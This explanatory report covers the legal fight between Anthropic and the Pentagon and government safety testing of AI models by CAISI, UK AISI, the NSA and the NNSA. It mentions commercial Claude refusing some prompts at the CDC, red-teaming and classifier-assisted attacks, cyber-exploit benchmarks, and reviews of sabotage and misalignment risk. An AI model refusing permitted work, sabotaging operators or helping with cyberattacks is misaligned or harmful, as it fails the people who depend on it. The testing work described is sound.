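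Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also claimed that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the claim about approving operations referred to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time.

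If Michael described the offer accurately, his concern is understandable, because any commander would worry about having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. But the offer was to loosen the restrictions in an emergency, and a fixed exception written in advance might have addressed his concern.

### The California ruling

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and had been imposed without the notice the Constitution requires.

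She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. In her reading, Congress was concerned with hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, rather than a company openly insisting on a contract term. There was little evidence of sabotage. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model after delivering it to the military, and could not see what users asked it. The Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped its argument about secret access and relied instead on a loss of trust.

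The Pentagon had skipped steps as well. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none.

Lin thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

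Joel Thayer disagreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for a think tank that supports much of Trump's agenda. He accepted that courts should review national security claims but thought Lin had discounted what the military needs from a supplier it depends on. He argued that a company that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for commanders, even if it does not intend to sabotage anything.

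### The appeals ruling

In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September the court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require bad intentions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the judges read "manipulate" as to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow it. The designation therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*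 Anthropic does it".

Katsas was also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

A model can refuse a task because of its training, even if the company has no way to switch the model off. This had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version. The incident shows that refusals are a risk, but it has little bearing on the two contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

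Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs as describing deception by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's approach makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA fears that ordinary licence terms could now exclude a technology company from defence work.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, so civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic again. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 Act.

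On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases.

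### Who limits military use of AI?

A supplier's contract turned out to be a weak limit on military use. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. A company can also change its own terms, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations. But the contract was the only limit in this dispute that the government could not change by itself, which is probably why the Pentagon fought so hard to remove it.

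Trump has since made such limits harder to keep. His June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Anthropic's terms may not have enabled it to disable, degrade or block a system, since it could not enforce them technically, but few suppliers will want to risk including similar terms.

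The Pentagon's own policy has more practical force than a contract because officers have to follow it. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012, under presidents of both parties. But the department can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive its reviews. The 2024 framework was even easier to remove. One sentence in a presidential memorandum ended it after less than 20 months.

Only Congress can set limits that bind every supplier and every defense secretary. "Any lawful use" is a reasonable contract term if the law already forbids the worst uses, but the law is incomplete on both subjects of the Anthropic dispute, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Constitution and surveillance laws protect Americans from many kinds of spying, but much less from an agency that buys personal data and analyzes it with AI.

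Congress has done more on nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human control over the president's decisions to use them. That policy remained when Trump rescinded the framework's similar ban. For autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09 and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

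Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on whether the June memorandum leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had backed new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, although a committee vote does not bind the Pentagon.

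## Testing AI models for security risks in the US and the UK

Rules for military use of AI don't cover what an ordinary customer might do with the same model. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are consumer products that people use to draft emails and fix spreadsheets, but they may also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a chemical weapon.

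Unlike a company that sells centrifuges, an AI company has to test its product to find out what it can do, and some of the tests require knowledge the company does not have. For example, to judge whether an answer about bomb design is dangerous, a tester has to know whether it is correct, and most of the people who know work for governments that forbid them to discuss it. The US and Britain therefore set up their own testing bodies, which both countries placed in civilian departments even though much of the work concerns national security.

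### The two institutes and their names

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US announced an institute of the same name that month, inside the civilian standards agency NIST. Ministers created the British institute without an Act of Parliament, and the American one began under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Neither institute started with the power to make a company hand over a model, so both have relied on voluntary agreements.

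Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime rather than bias or free speech. They also promised that it would work more closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and other security bodies. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he kept cyber, biological and chemical risks among the institute's main subjects. By October 2026 the American institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

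Britain's new name stressed security and the American one was meant to reassure companies, but both governments narrowed their civilian testers' work to weapons and hacking, the subjects that are hardest to publish on. A tester can openly discuss bias in a hiring tool, but not the details of how a model might help someone make a pathogen.

### Access to the models

CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for testing models before release, according to the announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of this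 testing takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the three new companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. Guardrails make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers need to know what a model could do without them, because users sometimes get around them and someone who stole the model could remove them.

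Anthropic also gave testers from both institutes direct access to the scores from its classifiers, the filters that check for signs of misuse. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the scores helped testers refine their attacks. The company was in daily contact with the testers at critical stages.

CAISI can get expertise it lacks from TRAINS, a testing group of defence, energy, homeland security and health officials. TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks (standardised tests) it intends to use.

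### The NSA's classified benchmark

In June 2026 the White House gave the most sensitive cyber testing to a security agency. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not list NIST among those the director must consult on this decision, although NIST has a say in designing the benchmarking process.

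The order also set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The order states that it does not authorise a licensing scheme, so a company can refuse to take part and still release its model.

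The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be a covered model. Any testing of it would depend on the company's agreement with CAISI.

CAISI was losing influence at the time. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the testing agreements. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for use inside government.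 Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The new framework is secret too. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September.

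The NSA has the expertise to test AI models for security risks, but it has the same conflict of interest as in cryptography. It breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in them.

### Testing for nuclear knowledge

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for governments to test AI models themselves. Much of the information needed for a thorough test is Restricted Data, which a company can't lawfully hold or publish without authorisation, so it could not write the hardest questions or mark the answers. If its model did produce a workable bomb design, the company might have created a nuclear secret on an ordinary server. In 2025, Anthropic called such tests "challenging for a private company acting alone", as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

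By then Anthropic had worked for over a year with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes this as work on deploying Claude safely in top secret environments. The work included red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model give dangerous answers.

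The partners then built a filter for the public version of Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA listed signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and the partners used the list to develop a classifier. They tested it on more than 300 invented prompts rather than customers' private conversations, and the NNSA then checked whether it had classified the prompts correctly.

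Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was right on 96% of 300 prompts in preliminary tests, and that the company began using it on real conversations. The roughly 12 mistakes could be dangerous conversations that it missed or harmless ones that it flagged. A false alarm rate of 1% could escape notice in a test this small, but it would produce 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations about nuclear technology. The invented prompts may also have been easier to judge than questions from a real spy trying to sound like a student.

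Anthropic published the accuracy figure and the general method, and promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach with other developers through an industry body. Neither partner has published what the red-teamers got Claude to reveal or the full list of warning signs. Outsiders can therefore judge roughly how well the filter worked on invented prompts in 2025, but not how dangerous the model would be without it.

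That limit is probably right for nuclear weapons, because a detailed account of a model's correct answers could help someone build a weapon. But the NNSA could say how many models it has tested since 2025 and whether their nuclear knowledge is improving.

### What the institutes publish about cyberattacks

The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, about six weeks after the reported halt to CAISI's publications, so the halt was not complete. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

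The first test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs code from websites in the Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

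The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so a real attack would usually be harder.

The institutes also combined results from different tests into a single score. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model with a 400-point lead has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the others because it comes from one benchmark.

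Because the figures are published, outsiders can check how strong the evidence is. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The result shows that the model can complete the attack, but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Only people with access can make the same check on the NSA's benchmark.

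The written results average the leading American models together without naming them. UK AISI has been more open in its own publications. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a named American model, and the institute's report on AI trends names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

CAISI's best-known recent reports are about Chinese models, partly because anyone can download many of these models and test them without a confidentiality agreement. The reports also suit American companies. In a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised its work for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

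Secrecy does not explain all of CAISI's omissions. The senior Democrat on the House committee on China complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish its findings "as appropriate". Publishing them would probably reveal little to an enemy, since anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square.

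### What they publish about chemistry and biology

The institutes publish less about chemical and biological risks, and mostly in summary form. In 2024 the British institute reported cyber, chemical and biological results for five models but replaced the models' names with colours, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The two institutes' joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published later that year, included biology.

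The main recent American example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI and released in October 2026. It has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

More worryingly, the models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. The researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Someone could use this finding to improve a model without seeing any of the questions.

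Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. The British institute gave a similar reason in 2024 for keeping its methods confidential, and it also restricts results that are commercially sensitive or relate to national security. These are good reasons to hide test questions and dangerous answers, but weaker reasons to hide a model's overall score or name.

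### Outside reviews by METR

Some companies let outside reviewers see confidential information. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their safety. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic shared an unredacted version (METR, 2026). In May, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk from AI that automates research (METR, 2026). Both reviews included an appendix describing how METR conducted them, and METR promised to revise its opinion publicly if Anthropic's final text changed significantly.

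*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) says that Anthropic's 186-page August risk report covers misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It notes that Anthropic set out the misalignment section more formally than the other two. An outsider can test the logic of a company's risk argument, but can't weigh evidence the company has removed from the public version.

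METR published two versions of each of its reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can see what it revised. Readers still can't check a judgment that rests on redacted evidence. The arrangement also depends on the company being willing to share its material and the reviewer being willing to criticise it.

### The White House accord and its auditors

Such reviews may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super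 intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
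| Say which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments do not include releasing the auditors' findings, and the minimum standards are internal, so a company may be able to pass by setting undemanding ones. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

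The companies will also choose the auditors. In a November opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair because a company can replace an auditor who asks too much.

The published commitments do not give auditors access to classified results. Auditors would need security clearances and official permission, and a company could not decide on its own to share what the NSA had told it. The June order lets officials share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a phrase that might be read broadly enough to include auditors. Unless officials agree to share with auditors, an auditor could approve a company's controls without knowing about the government's most serious finding on its model.

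The task force that agreed on the deadlines could arrange this access. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of his deputies there is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. An intelligence chief is therefore overseeing corporate safety measures that are mostly ordinary. He is well placed to get auditors security clearances, but has less reason to make their work public.

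### Should the government publish its tests?

Publishing a test of AI models' hacking ability could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Public scores could also show criminals which model to use or steal. Companies might share less with testers if they expected every weakness to be reported in the news. These concerns are more than theoretical because unreleased models have found flaws in widely used encryption, as announced in December.

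Secret tests can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. A benchmark may be too easy, or testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. Officials may also set the threshold for a "covered" model for political or commercial reasons. Tech Policy Press adds that companies will presumably learn their own scores but the public will not, and that even some of a model's developers may lack the clearance to see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions.

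Secrecy also affects competition, because a small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules it has not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and that groups on the left and right wanted it published. The rules are also much less sensitive than the test questions.

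How much governments withhold about a test should depend on its subject. Almost any detail of a test for nuclear risks may be dangerous. For cyber risks, the Kimi K3 report shows that governments can publish scores, methods and limitations without revealing a new attack. If the NSA considers even that too risky for unreleased American models, it could publish how many it has tested, how many crossed its threshold and how often a company changed a model as a result. These figures would not help a hacker, but they would let Congress see whether the tests had any effect.
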